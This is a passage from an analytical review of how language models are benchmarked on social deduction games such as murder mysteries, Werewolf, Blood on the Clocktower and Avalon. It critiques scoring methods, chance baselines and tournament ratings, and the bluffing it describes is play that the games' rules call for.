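| Clue Investigation Capability (CIC) | Effort in searching for clues | Count of clues |
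| Interactivity Capability Index (ICI) | Reasoning, communication, observation and creativity | Ratings by GPT-4-turbo |
| Script Compliance Index (SCI) | Keeping to the assigned role | Half rating by GPT-4-turbo, half text comparison |

The Victory score is the reciprocal of the culprit's rank in the vote, averaged over the scripts. A model earns 100 points when the culprit ranks first, 50 when second, and 20 when fifth. The score is not a win rate, since the model earns points in the last two cases even though the civilians lose.

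For the TII, each player $c$ gives another player $c'$ a trust score $P_T$ and a suspicion score $P_S$, both 0, 1 or 2. The index is the share of trust in the total:

$$\text{TII}_{c'}=\frac{\sum_{c\neq c'}P_T(c,c')}{\sum_{c\neq c'}P_S(c,c')+\sum_{c\neq c'}P_T(c,c')}$$

Suppose three players rate Anna, giving her 2, 1 and 1 for trust and 0, 1 and 1 for suspicion. Her TII is 4/(2 + 4), or 67 on a scale to 100. If all three had given her 1 for trust and 0 for suspicion, it would have been 3/3, or 100, even though their total trust in her would have been lower. She can therefore get a perfect score with little trust, as long as nobody suspects her.

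The CIC divides the clues that the characters uncover by all the clues they could have uncovered:

$$\text{CIC}=\sum_{c}\frac{CN_c}{CA}$$

Here $CN_c$ is the number of clues that character $c$ investigated and $CA$ is the total. The overall scores pool all 284 clues in the eight scripts, so the museum script, with 82 clues, counts almost six times as much as the one with 14. An agent that questions a suspect gives up a chance to investigate, so a low score may reflect a preference for asking questions. In the ten-character script, *Bride in Filial Dress*, none of the five main models uncovered any clues.

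For the ICI, GPT-4-turbo reads the game and the true solution and rates each character on four abilities from 0 to 20. In the published ratings, the index is the average of these four scores multiplied by five, so a character with scores of 12, 13, 12 and 12 gets 61.25.

The SCI averages two numbers. The first is GPT-4-turbo's rating of how well the agent played its role. For the second, a model tries to reconstruct the character's script from what the character said and did, and Rouge-L measures how many words the reconstruction and the original share in the same order. Few words match, so even good role-playing gets a middling SCI. One character with a role-playing rating of 18 out of 20 had an SCI of 53.39, which implies a Rouge-L of about 17 out of 100. With the same overlap, a perfect rating would have raised the SCI only to 58. In the main results, every model's SCI therefore falls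 between 48 and 51, and small differences between models mean little.

### How often the models found the culprit

Cai and colleagues tested five models, all now old. The last column shows the number of scripts in which the culprit received the most votes.

| Model | Victory | TII | CIC | ICI | SCI | Culprit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.11 | 47.13 | 27.46 | 70.06 | 49.10 | 1 of 8 |
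| GPT-4 | 34.69 | 76.32 | 19.01 | 76.54 | 50.42 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.01 | 78.69 | 35.92 | 76.80 | 51.29 | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 51.81 | 75.78 | 18.66 | 74.92 | 50.57 | 2 of 8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 31.89 | 53.85 | 20.07 | 71.60 | 48.13 | 1 of 8 |

The culprit came first in the vote in only seven of the 40 games. MIRAGE has no random-play baseline, but one is easy to estimate. If the vote were random, a culprit among $n$ suspects would come first with probability $1/n$. Excluding the two-character script, where no model put the culprit first, the culprit would come first by chance in about 5.3 of the remaining 35 games, compared with seven for the models. Random placing would give an average Victory score of about 38 on the other seven scripts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GLM-4-9B scored between 31 and 33 on them, while GPT-4o and Qwen-2-7B scored 50 and 52.

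So it isn't clear that these models solved cases at all, and their ranking is even less certain. Each model played each of the eight scripts only once, because a full run with GPT-4 cost $600 to $700. Qwen-2-7B leads GPT-4o by just under five points, and moving the culprit from second place to first in one game would raise a model's average by more than six. Cai and colleagues call Qwen-2-7B's result surprising, but chance is enough to explain it with so few games.

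The indices do little to explain which models solved the cases. GPT-4o uncovered 102 of the 284 clues and Qwen-2-7B only 53, yet Qwen-2-7B had the higher Victory score. In a separate run of 100 rounds, Qwen-2-7B found clues quickly at first and then more slowly, while the clues that pointed to the culprit came in irregular jumps. The paper attributes the slowdown to agents turning their attention from the environment to each other, but any search slows down as fewer clues remain. Progress on the key clues will also always look more irregular than progress on ordinary ones because there are fewer of them.

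The interactivity scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4-turbo ranked GPT-4o first of the three GPT models, GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5 first, and GPT-4o ranked GPT-4 first. Cai and colleagues chose GPT-4-turbo as the most stable judge and compared its rankings with those of human annotators on the museum script. They found moderate to strong agreement on interactivity, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.60 and 0.87. These values are consistent with rankings of the script's six characters. If those were what was ranked, the agreement doesn't show whether the judge ranks models as people would.

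### Trust in a guilty player

A high TII means that the other players have been fooled if the character is the culprit, but that they have judged correctly if the character is innocent. The main table averages over all characters, most of them innocent, so GPT-4o's 78.69 is no evidence that it is gullible. It would be more useful to report the culprit's TII next to the average for the innocent characters, since players who can tell them apart should give the culprit a much lower score.

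The culprit also rates everyone else, and its ratings enter their scores. In MIRAGE, these ratings probably don't reflect the culprit's knowledge that the others are innocent or its interest in casting suspicion on them. Whichever character is rating, the prompts for both ratings include the public conversation but not the rater's own script, and they tell the model to act as an objective observer and assess the logic of what a character said.

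Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Qwen-2-7B played the culprit and four other models played the civilians. In one version, the harness forced the culprit to reveal its guilt. Trust scores barely changed, with the largest fall being from 73.00 to 69.14, for Qwen-1.5-7B. Cai and colleagues conclude that most models kept trusting the culprit after it confessed. However, these scores match the averages over all characters. In a script with seven characters, a 27-point drop in trust in the culprit alone would lower the average by less than four points.

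The paper also says that Yi-1.5-9B was the only model to become more suspicious of confessed culprits, but its TII rose from 55.73 to 57.57, which means more trust overall under the paper's own formula. Its Victory score rose from 31.28 to 50.00 after the confessions, while those of the other three models fell, in one case from 38.96 to 23.80. Since a confession should make the vote easy, either the civilians ignored it or one run per script is too noisy to detect even an effect this large.

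### Asking the agents about the case

Wu and colleagues also question the agents about the case, because an agent can vote correctly by luck. They collected 1,115 Chinese scripts from the internet and used four in their experiments, each with four or five players.

GPT models generated 720 factual questions from the characters' scripts, such as whom a character's brother works for. The researchers wrote 56 inferential multiple-choice questions by hand, such as who made the thump that Dr. Ling heard. Answering these requires facts from several scripts. For the inferential questions, they report overall accuracy, which counts all correct answers, and informed accuracy, which counts only those for which the agent also gave the right reasons.

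Agents answered about 77% of factual questions about their own scripts. For other players' scripts, the figure depended on the software around the model.

| Agent design | Correct on other players' scripts |
|---|---|
| No memory of the conversation | 30.5% |
| Retrieves relevant past messages | 40.2% |
| Also adds missing facts from its script to its answers | 47.1% |
| Also checks its answers against its script, up to three times | 49.8% |

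The most elaborate design also had the highest civilian win rate and the largest share of votes correctly naming the murderer. In another comparison, agents received everyone's full scripts, so they did not need to get information from other players. With GPT-4, these agents did best on the inferential questions. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 while keeping the information the same doubled or nearly tripled accuracy. So even in 2023, agents lost points both because they failed to learn facts from each other and because the weaker model failed to combine the facts it had.

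The added steps make players give fuller answers that stay true to their scripts, even when the player is the murderer and should be hiding information. With the most elaborate design, agents answered 51.4% of questions about the murderer's script and 49.5% of those about civilians' scripts. Many of the questions concern harmless facts, but the other players should still have known less about a murderer who hid things well. Some of the increase in the civilians' win rate may have come from murderers who revealed too much.

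### Adding pictures

*WhodunitBench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 scripts with image clues such as maps and documents. In one case, a picture shows that the victim's organs are mirrored, so his heart is on the right. A text clue mentions a knife wound on the left side of his chest, so a player can infer that the knife didn't kill him. Annotators wrote out such chains of reasoning and turned them into 1,308 multiple-choice questions. Another 1,911 test whether a model can read the scripts and images.

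The benchmark also has an arena in which one model plays all the innocent characters and another plays the murderer, which avoids the ambiguity of self-play. Playing the innocent characters, GPT-4V won 24.2% of its games on average, Claude 19.2%, Gemini 16.9%, Yi-Vision 11.1% and Qwen-VL-Plus 10.6%. With five suspects, a random vote would be right 20% of the time. These models have since been replaced several times, so the figures are only of historical interest.

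One opponent in the arena was a simple program that looks up answers in its own script and says "I don't know" when it finds none. It confesses if another player suspects it and it finds text confirming its guilt. GPT-4V caught this program in 25.0% of games, as often as it caught Claude and less often than it caught Gemini (29.5%). Xie and colleagues suggest that stronger models talk too much when guilty. A program that can confess should be easy to catch, so the innocent players must rarely have asked it the right question or made use of the answer.

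The question results suggest the same weakness. Against this program, GPT-4V correctly answered 93.6% of questions about long scripts and up to 59% of the reasoning questions, where guessing gives 25%. But its agents brought out at most 20% of the key clues in discussion. One of them invented a janitor as an alibi, and an agent running on Qwen asked which song another player liked most. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix social skill with reasoning. To separate the two, they suggest giving the key clues to the innocent side, much as Wu and colleagues did with full scripts.

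The most direct successor is *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, by Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026). They had strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro write new mysteries with clues, dialogue and questions, and trained small models on these and human-annotated data. On WhodunitBench, training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified the murderer from 20.1% to 35.0%, and the 7B version's rate from 25.6% to 36.9%. Mistral-small3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model without this training, reached 33.1%.

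The paper compares these results with GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude, but the figures for all three are averages from the 2024 arena. They don't show how well a current flagship model would do, and the results may not be comparable. The improvement over the untrained small models is better evidence. The 3B model reached 34.2% when trained on the synthetic mysteries alone, almost as high as with both kinds of data, so familiarity with human-written scripts can't explain most of the improvement.

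### Where the right answer falls short

An author's solution settles who did it, whatever a judge thinks, but it helps evaluate only the vote. The rest of the evaluation has to deal with players whose goals conflict with the truth. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) describes this conflict from a game developer's side. A character in a mystery has to deceive, deflect and hide facts until the right moment, while the author wants everything it says to fit the story. In the paper's design, one model selects what the character may reveal, a second writes the dialogue, and a third checks whether the dialogue conveyed the information.

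MIRAGE's script index handles this conflict badly. Its text comparison gives a character a higher score when a model can reconstruct the character's script from the game, so a murderer who hides the crime well can lose points. After Zhong and colleagues' training, the 7B model was much better at identifying murderers but slightly worse at staying in character, with its role-playing score falling from 7.11 to 6.82 out of 10.

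There are also few scripts, and their solutions may be in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues took theirs from public websites, as did Xie and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues have published theirs. A model that has read the solution could vote correctly without asking any questions. One could test for this by rewriting a script so that another character is guilty and checking whether the model still accuses the original culprit.

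The board game Clue avoids the problem because the solution changes every game. *How Clued up are LLMs?* (Ansell and Toney) presents a text version for six agents, in which the harness randomly draws one of six suspects, one of six weapons and one of nine rooms. With 324 possible solutions, a correct accusation is much harder to guess than a correct vote among six characters. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash won four of 18 games with a correct accusation. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) uses the same environment but lets the remaining players continue after the first correct accusation, so each game yields a result for every agent. Clue has no motives or alibis, and no player has a reason to protect the murderer, so it mostly tests deduction.

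## Werewolf tournaments scored by who wins

Werewolf's rules determine who wins, so the whole game can be scored, not just the vote as in a murder mystery. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 31,500 games between eight language models on Google's public platform of the same name. The rules used are close to the classic ones, so they also serve as an introduction to the game.

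### A night, a day and the software in between

Two of the eight players are Werewolves. The other six form the village, which consists of a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. As in most such games, only the Werewolves know who is on their side.

Each night the Doctor chooses someone to protect, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose a victim. The Werewolves vote one after the other, and the second sees the first's choice. If they disagree, nobody dies. In the morning the moderator announces any death and the dead player's role. The survivors speak in turn, at most twice each, and then vote in turn on whom to exile. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled. Otherwise, the exiled player's role becomes public. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as other players.

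The harness keeps a log of events, each with a list of the players who may see it. When the Seer checks a player, the result appears only in the Seer's later prompts, while a speech appears in everyone's. A model's prompt contains the rules, its role, the current state of the game, the events it may see, its own earlier reasoning, and its current task, such as casting a vote. The model replies with a public action and reasoning that no other player sees. A Werewolf can use this reasoning to keep notes for later turns on the lies it has told.

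The prompt also tells every model to put its team's victory above its own survival. A Villager may have to risk exile to expose a Werewolf, and without this instruction it would be unclear whether a model that refused to take that risk was playing badly or just trying to stay alive.

Some losses have little to do with social skill. If a model's reply stays unreadable after several retries, the player forfeits the turn and can miss a chance to speak or vote. When the log outgrows the model's input limit, the harness keeps the latest 75% and tries again. This cuts the players' first-day claims first, and a model often needs those claims to notice a later contradiction.

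### Earlier tournaments

*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* had models play Werewolf in 2023. In 2024, *Werewolf Arena* had different models play each other, with the same eight roles as Game Arena, on the grounds that such contests need no human raters and stay useful as models improve. Its players bid for turns, so the game also tests when they choose to speak. Game Arena's fixed turns don't test timing, but they guarantee every player a chance to speak.

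Foaster, the French startup that ran the round-robin tournament in which Kimi-K2's wolf gave himself away, built on *Werewolf Arena* in 2025. Foaster's games have six players: two wolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties, because they would otherwise have almost nothing to discuss on the first day. One model controls both wolves and another controls the whole village.

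Each pair of the seven models played ten games, for a total of 210 games and 60 per model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, or 58 of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B came last with 15%.

Foaster balanced the roles within each pair and rated every model separately as wolf and as villager. Grok 4, a later addition, has a slightly lower wolf rating than Kimi-K2 (1134 against 1168) but a much higher villager rating (1312 against 1091). Foaster also recorded how each speech changed the other players' voting intentions, which is a finer measure than the result of the game.

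### What a village would win by chance

If we ignore the Seer's and the Doctor's powers, it is easy to calculate how often a village in Game Arena's setup would win by exiling players at random. Two Werewolves and five others remain after the first night. From then on, the village exiles one random player each day, and the Werewolves kill one villager each night. The table starts with the shortest endgame because the longer ones lead into it.

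| Werewolves | Others | What a random exile leads to | Village's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Werewolf exiled (1/3): the village wins. Otherwise it loses. | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4 | Werewolf exiled (1/5): the village wins. Otherwise the next night leaves 1 and 2. | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 |
| 2 | 3 | Werewolf exiled (2/5): the next night leaves 1 and 2. Otherwise the village loses. | 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 |
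| 2 | 5 | Werewolf exiled (2/7): the next night leaves 1 and 4. Otherwise it leaves 2 and 3. | 8/35 |

The last row combines the two above it:

$$\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{7}{15}+\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{15}=\frac{24}{105}=\frac{8}{35}\approx 23\%$$

The 23% figure overstates the chances of a village that knows nothing, because real Werewolves don't vote at random. Suppose one Werewolf and two villagers remain. If the Werewolf votes for a villager and each villager votes for one of the other two players at random, the Werewolf is eliminated only when both villagers choose it. The village's chance is then 1/4 instead of 1/3.

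If the Doctor saves the victim on the first night and never again, the village starts the day with two Werewolves and six others. It still gets at most three exiles before the Werewolves win, but it has one more suspect each time. If it exiles at random, its chance of winning therefore falls to 5/32, or about 16%. The extra player helps only if the village can learn something from him.

The number of players also matters. Foaster's six-player game has two wolves and three villagers left after the first night (the third row of the table). If exiles were random and the wolves won once they equalled the villagers in number, the village would win only 13% of the time. Winning half its games would therefore be a better result for a village in Foaster's game than in Game Arena's.

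### Balancing the rules

Game Arena's designers found that the usual rules heavily favoured the village. In their pilot games, the Seer announced herself on the first day and the Doctor, who stayed hidden, protected her every night, so the Werewolves couldn't kill her and she identified another player each night.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured the imbalance by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules.

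| Rules | Village win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard: random first speaker and voter, a tie exiles someone at random, the Doctor may protect anyone | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| The Doctor may not protect himself | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Also a fixed order of speaking and voting, and a tie removes nobody | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Also an order that rotates each day, and the Doctor may not protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

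The last set became the official rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the village's 73.4% win rate under the standard rules to the alliance of Seer and Doctor, but their figures fit that explanation poorly. The biggest drop in that rate, nearly 12 points, came while the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. When the designers banned this, the rate fell only another 3.9 points, which could be chance given the margins of error.

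The change to how ties are handled may have mattered more. Under the standard rules, a split vote still removed a player, who could be a Werewolf. Under the new rules, a tie removes nobody and the village loses a day, and a Werewolf who votes late may be able to cause one. But the designers changed the speaking order at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

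It is also unclear how much of the village's success comes from talking. Its win rate of 56.7% is about 34 points above the 23% for random exiles, but the Seer and the Doctor account for some of that difference. Running the same games with all the roles but no discussion would show how much discussion adds.

These rates all come from Gemini 3 Pro playing against itself. Under the same rules, the village would win more often with a model that was worse at lying but equally good at detecting lies. The designers use the rates as a guide to which rules help which side, and self-play is good enough for that.

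### Separating the role from the model

Sometimes a player's chance of winning depends almost entirely on its role. In *Triadic Werewolf*, where three models played 60 games, the Jester, who wins by being voted out, won 60–70% of games, while the Werewolves never won more than 20%. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games, so he won. A model assigned the Jester role most often would top a table of raw win rates even if it played no better than the others.

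In 31,500 games with random roles, such luck evens out. But six of the eight seats belong to the village, so an overall win rate mostly reflects village play. Suppose model X wins 50% of its games as a Werewolf and 60% on the village side, while model Y wins 40% and 62%. Their overall win rates are almost equal, at 57.5% and 56.5%, even though X's win rate as a Werewolf is ten points higher.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a method called game-theoretic evaluation, which gives more weight to roles that tell models apart. They start from $v(m,r)$, the share of games that model $m$ won in role $r$, and set up an imaginary game on top of these figures. Two of its three players each choose a model, $a$ and $b$, and the third chooses a role. The payoffs are

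$$u_A = v(a,r)-v(b,r),\qquad u_B=-u_A,\qquad u_{\text{role}}=|u_A|$$

The first two players want the stronger model for the role in question, and the third wants the role where the two models differ most. If X and Y were the only models, the third player would choose Werewolf, where they differ by ten points, over the village, where they differ by two.

The researchers then look for a correlated equilibrium, a stable way of playing this imaginary game. In effect, a referee draws a role and two models at random from some distribution and privately tells each player what to choose. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player could expect to gain by ignoring the referee. Many distributions usually qualify, so the researchers take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its weight over as many models and roles as possible. The more familiar Nash equilibrium might put all the weight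 on a single role, so a few lucky games in that role could decide the ranking.

A model's rating is its average lead in win rate over its opponents, across the opponents and roles that the referee draws. A rating of −5% means roughly that the model wins five fewer games per hundred than its opponents do in the same roles. The referee mostly draws strong models as opponents, so the best models have ratings near zero and the rest have ratings below zero.

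The method also accounts for noise in the win rates. Before solving the game, the researchers replace each gap in win rates with the probability that the first model is actually better in that role. When there is little data, this probability is close to one half, and the role player gains little by choosing that role.

A rating of this kind depends on which other models are in the pool. If a new model is very good as a Seer, the equilibrium gives the Seer's role more weight, and every other model's rating can change even though none of them has played differently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons over time are difficult because models are added and retired.

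### The ratings of early 2026

The table gives the eight models' ratings in percentage points. The Elo column is based on comparisons between pairs of models in the same games, with the weakest model set at zero. The last column shows the models' winnings at poker.

| Model | Werewolf rating (95% interval) | Werewolf Elo | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 | −15 |
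| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 | −19 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 | −95 |

Gemini 3 Pro is clearly first on both measures. Second place is uncertain because the intervals for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 overlap and their Elo ratings differ by only two points. The order of the two Grok models is also uncertain.

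Both methods rank the models in the same order, as do two voting rules that the researchers tried. The elaborate method is useful for showing which roles a model plays well.

The gaps are small because each model controlled only one of eight seats. A Villager who plays well still has five teammates, who may vote for the wrong person. GPT-5 could win 97% of Foaster's games because it filled every seat on its team. Telling models apart takes many more games at mixed tables, but these games test whether a model can work with players that reason differently. The researchers also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in the same role. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro raised the estimated win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced.

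The ranking would have been much less certain with fewer games. In the full data, no three models form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained two such cycles on average. A small tournament of this kind can therefore produce these cycles by chance alone.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to score the quality of play directly, without much success. Players' identifications were correct about 65% of the time for every model. All the models scored close to the maximum for successful voting, because players settle on a target during the discussion and then vote together to avoid standing out. Survival of the important roles was no better a measure, since it counts against a team that sacrifices a player to win.

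### Why the Seer is hard to play

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost ground when they played the Seer, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the first two models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. (They also describe both Gemini models as contributing positively in every role, which is hard to square with Gemini 3 Flash's negative total.)

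One of Foaster's games shows how a Seer can lose despite correctly identifying a werewolf. Charlie, a werewolf played by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, had just become mayor. Alice, the Seer, played by Grok 4, announced on her first turn that she had checked Charlie and found that he was a werewolf. Charlie didn't dispute the check. He called her accusation rushed and divisive and asked the others to stay united, and they voted Alice out.

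A villager has little reason to invent such an accusation, so one of the two was almost certainly a wolf, and the village picked the wrong one. Alice could have presented her evidence better, but the listeners also failed to ask why a villager would lie. A model's low rating as Seer therefore depends partly on the other players. The model could also rate low because it chooses poorly whom to check, or because it is so conspicuous that the Werewolves kill it early.

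### Google's part in the test

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) calls the platform independent. She is a product manager at Google DeepMind, which built it with Google Cloud and Kaggle, a Google subsidiary. The designers balanced Werewolf by watching a Gemini model play, and the same model then came first.

All the models play by the same rules, so balancing the two sides doesn't favour any of them directly. It could favour one indirectly, because Gemini's habits determined which tactics looked too strong and which the designers left alone. There is little sign that this decided the ranking. Google has published the harness and the game records, so outsiders can check them. A Gemini model also did not stay on top for long. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported on 2 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had taken first place with a rating of 0.08%, ahead of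 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38%. He gives no intervals, so a lead of less than half a point may not mean much.

Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the ratings are most useful as a demonstration of the method and a record of how they played in early 2026.

### The same models at poker

Like Werewolf, poker involves hidden information and bluffing, but Game Arena's version has no conversation. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em. They play each deal twice with the cards swapped, so neither model benefits from better cards. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) won per 100 hands.

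The ranking is very different in poker. Gemini 3 Pro, first at Werewolf, came eighth of ten and lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands (interval 11 to 19). It played too cautiously. When an opponent opened with a raise, it gave up its big blind 44% of the time, more than any other model, while the winner, GPT-5.2, did so 8% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also led at chess, so it was first in both chess and Werewolf when Kelly announced the Werewolf ranking on 2 February 2026. The poker ranking followed two days later.

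Grok 4, by contrast, ranked seventh of eight at Werewolf but third at poker. At poker it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it won a lot from the weak ones, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

Bluffing takes different abilities in different games. A poker player bluffs one opponent with a bet and can calculate what the bluff is worth, while a Werewolf has to tell a consistent story to several players who compare what they hear. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since the poker prompt, written with the help of professionals, told models which general strategy to follow. A high Werewolf ranking is weak evidence about other kinds of games, and even weaker evidence about situations outside games.

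### Blood on the Clocktower

Patel's 386 Clocktower games, published in November 2026, cover newer models. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. Building the harness and playing the games cost about $20,000 in API credits, or at most $52 a game, which helps explain why such tests stay small. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, the first flagship model released in 2026. That lead gives GPT-6 Astra an expected win rate of 92% between the two.

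The margins of error on Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, give an idea of how precise a figure like this is. Its 27 entries, which don't include GPT-6 Astra, have played 1,560 games, an average of about 116 each. Most of the margins are between 50 and 90 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1617 ± 70. If both of Patel's ratings had margins of 70, the gap between them would have a margin of about 100. Astra's expected win rate would then be between 87% and 95%, so more games aren't needed to show that it plays Clocktower much better than Opus 4.6.

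The top eight entries on Clocktower Radio are within 71 points of each other, about one margin of error, so their order could easily change with more games.

Clocktower Radio plays mirrored games, in which two models play each other and then swap sides. Without the swap, a model that played good more often would look stronger than it is, because the good team won 60% of all games. Models with similar ratings can also have different win rates on each side. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro are only seven rating points apart, but Gemini won 81% of its games as good and 45% as evil, while DeepSeek won 67% and 63%. The older DeepSeek V3.2 did much better as evil, winning 37% of those games but only 13% of its games as good.

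Patel concludes that models have become better at staying coherent over a long game, coordinating and reasoning strategically. The rating gap is consistent with all three improvements but doesn't show which of them caused it. It may also exist because Astra learned more about Clocktower from its training data or follows the game's complicated rules more reliably. Copies of one model may find it easier to coordinate with each other, so the 92% might not hold if Astra were teamed with other models.

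The transcripts show what the better play looks like. In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil and Claude Opus 4.6 played good. The village had correctly accused Jules of being the Demon. One of his minions had the power to take his place if he died, and she noted privately that the village would have no way to know this had happened. So she joined in accusing Jules, on the condition that the village execute Harper next if Jules's execution didn't end the game. Harper had truthfully claimed to be the Saint, a good player whose execution makes evil win at once. He agreed to the deal because he was convinced that Jules's death would end the game, and Jules used his last words to hold the village to it.

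The trap works because the village would treat it as evidence against Harper if the game continued. That would show only that a Demon was still alive, which a minion inheriting the role would explain just as well. This happens often enough that a good team should consider it. On Clocktower Radio, a minion took over from a dead Demon 137 times in 1,560 games, and villages executed the Saint 71 times.

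Patel's examples don't include counts like these, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5.5 sets such traps in every tenth game or did it once. The examples also don't show how often similar plans failed. A minion who urges the village to kill her own Demon loses the game if her power fails, and a transcript of that would look like a blunder. Someone could settle the question by going through all 386 games and counting how many evil teams had a chance to give up a player on purpose, how many of those planned it in private, and how many of the teams that planned it won.

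## Avalon and reasoning from public evidence

Players in Werewolf and Clocktower learn a good deal from who dies. Nobody is eliminated in Avalon, so the group has to work out who is lying from what everyone says and does in the open. Avalon was released in 2012 as a standalone successor to the board game The Resistance and takes five to ten players.

In a five-player game, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know who is evil, and so does one good player, Merlin. The other two good players, the Servants, know only which side they are on. The good side needs three successful quests out of five, and each quest follows the same steps.

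1. A leader proposes a team. The five quests need two, three, two, three and three players.
2. The players discuss the proposal and then vote on it, all at once and in public. If a majority approves, the team goes. Otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team.
3. Each member of the team secretly plays a success card or a fail card. Everyone sees how many fail cards there were but not who played them. One is enough to fail the quest.

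Players on the good side always play success. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, evil can still win if one of its players, the Assassin, correctly guesses who Merlin is. So Merlin has to steer the group without showing how much he knows, and Servants sometimes pretend to have secret knowledge to draw the Assassin's guess. If the group rejects four proposals in a row, some versions of the game let the fifth go ahead without a vote, while others give evil the win if the fifth is also rejected.

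In Werewolf, players often learn the role of someone they exile, but in Avalon no role becomes public before the end of the game. Players instead have a growing public record of who proposed each team, who voted for it, who went on the mission and how many fail cards came up. Anyone can calculate what this record implies about each player's role, so researchers can compare an agent's beliefs with the result.

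### What one failed quest reveals

Suppose the players are Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve. There are ten possible evil pairs, and each player is in four of them, so each is evil with probability 2/5. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, and one fail card comes up. At least one of them must be evil, which rules out Carol and Dave, Carol and Eve, and Dave and Eve. Seven pairs remain. Alice is in four of these and Carol in two:

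$$P(\text{Alice is evil})=\frac{4}{7}\approx 57\%,\qquad P(\text{Carol is evil})=\frac{2}{7}\approx 29\%$$

These are the probabilities for an onlooker. A good player also knows her own side, and this changes the count.

| Who is reasoning | Alice | Bob | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| An onlooker | 57% | 57% | 29% |
| Carol, if she is good | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Alice, if she is good | – | 100% | 33% |

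If Alice is good, she now knows that Bob is evil. But she can't prove it, because Bob can say the same about her. The others have to decide whom to believe without any help from the cards.

A successful quest is harder to interpret, since evil players may play success to gain trust. If they always sabotaged, a success would prove that Alice and Bob are both good. If each evil player sabotages half the time, the three possible evil pairs without Alice or Bob keep their full weight, the six with one of them count half, and the pair of Alice and Bob counts a quarter. Alice and Bob then each have a 1.75/6.25, or 28%, probability of being evil. If evil players never sabotage the first quest, that probability stays at 40% after a success.

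Players' statements are also hard to interpret, because good players share evidence while evil players invent it or present it misleadingly. *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of Avalon games for research on detecting deception, argues that existing datasets label strategies or individual lies but don't connect what a player says with the reason for saying it. For example, Alice might say "Bob must be evil" because she has concluded that he is, or because she is evil and wants to hide it.

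The public record can also expose Merlin. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which players 1, 2 and 3 go on a quest that fails with a single fail card. Player 3 announces that players 1 and 2 are both evil, since both voted for the team and he voted against it. The card alone would leave a good player in his position with five possible evil pairs, only one of which is players 1 and 2. His accusation is correct, but the Assassin concludes that a Servant could not have been so sure, and player 3 is indeed Merlin. A correct deduction made too confidently can therefore lose the game, which is one more reason to rate each role separately, as the Werewolf tournaments do.

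### AvalonBench and its simple bots

AvalonBench, an early test of language models at this game, had them play among rule-based bots that ignore what players say and how they vote. The Servant bot lists every possible assignment of sides, eliminates those the fail cards rule out, as in the example above, and supports only the teams most likely to be all good.

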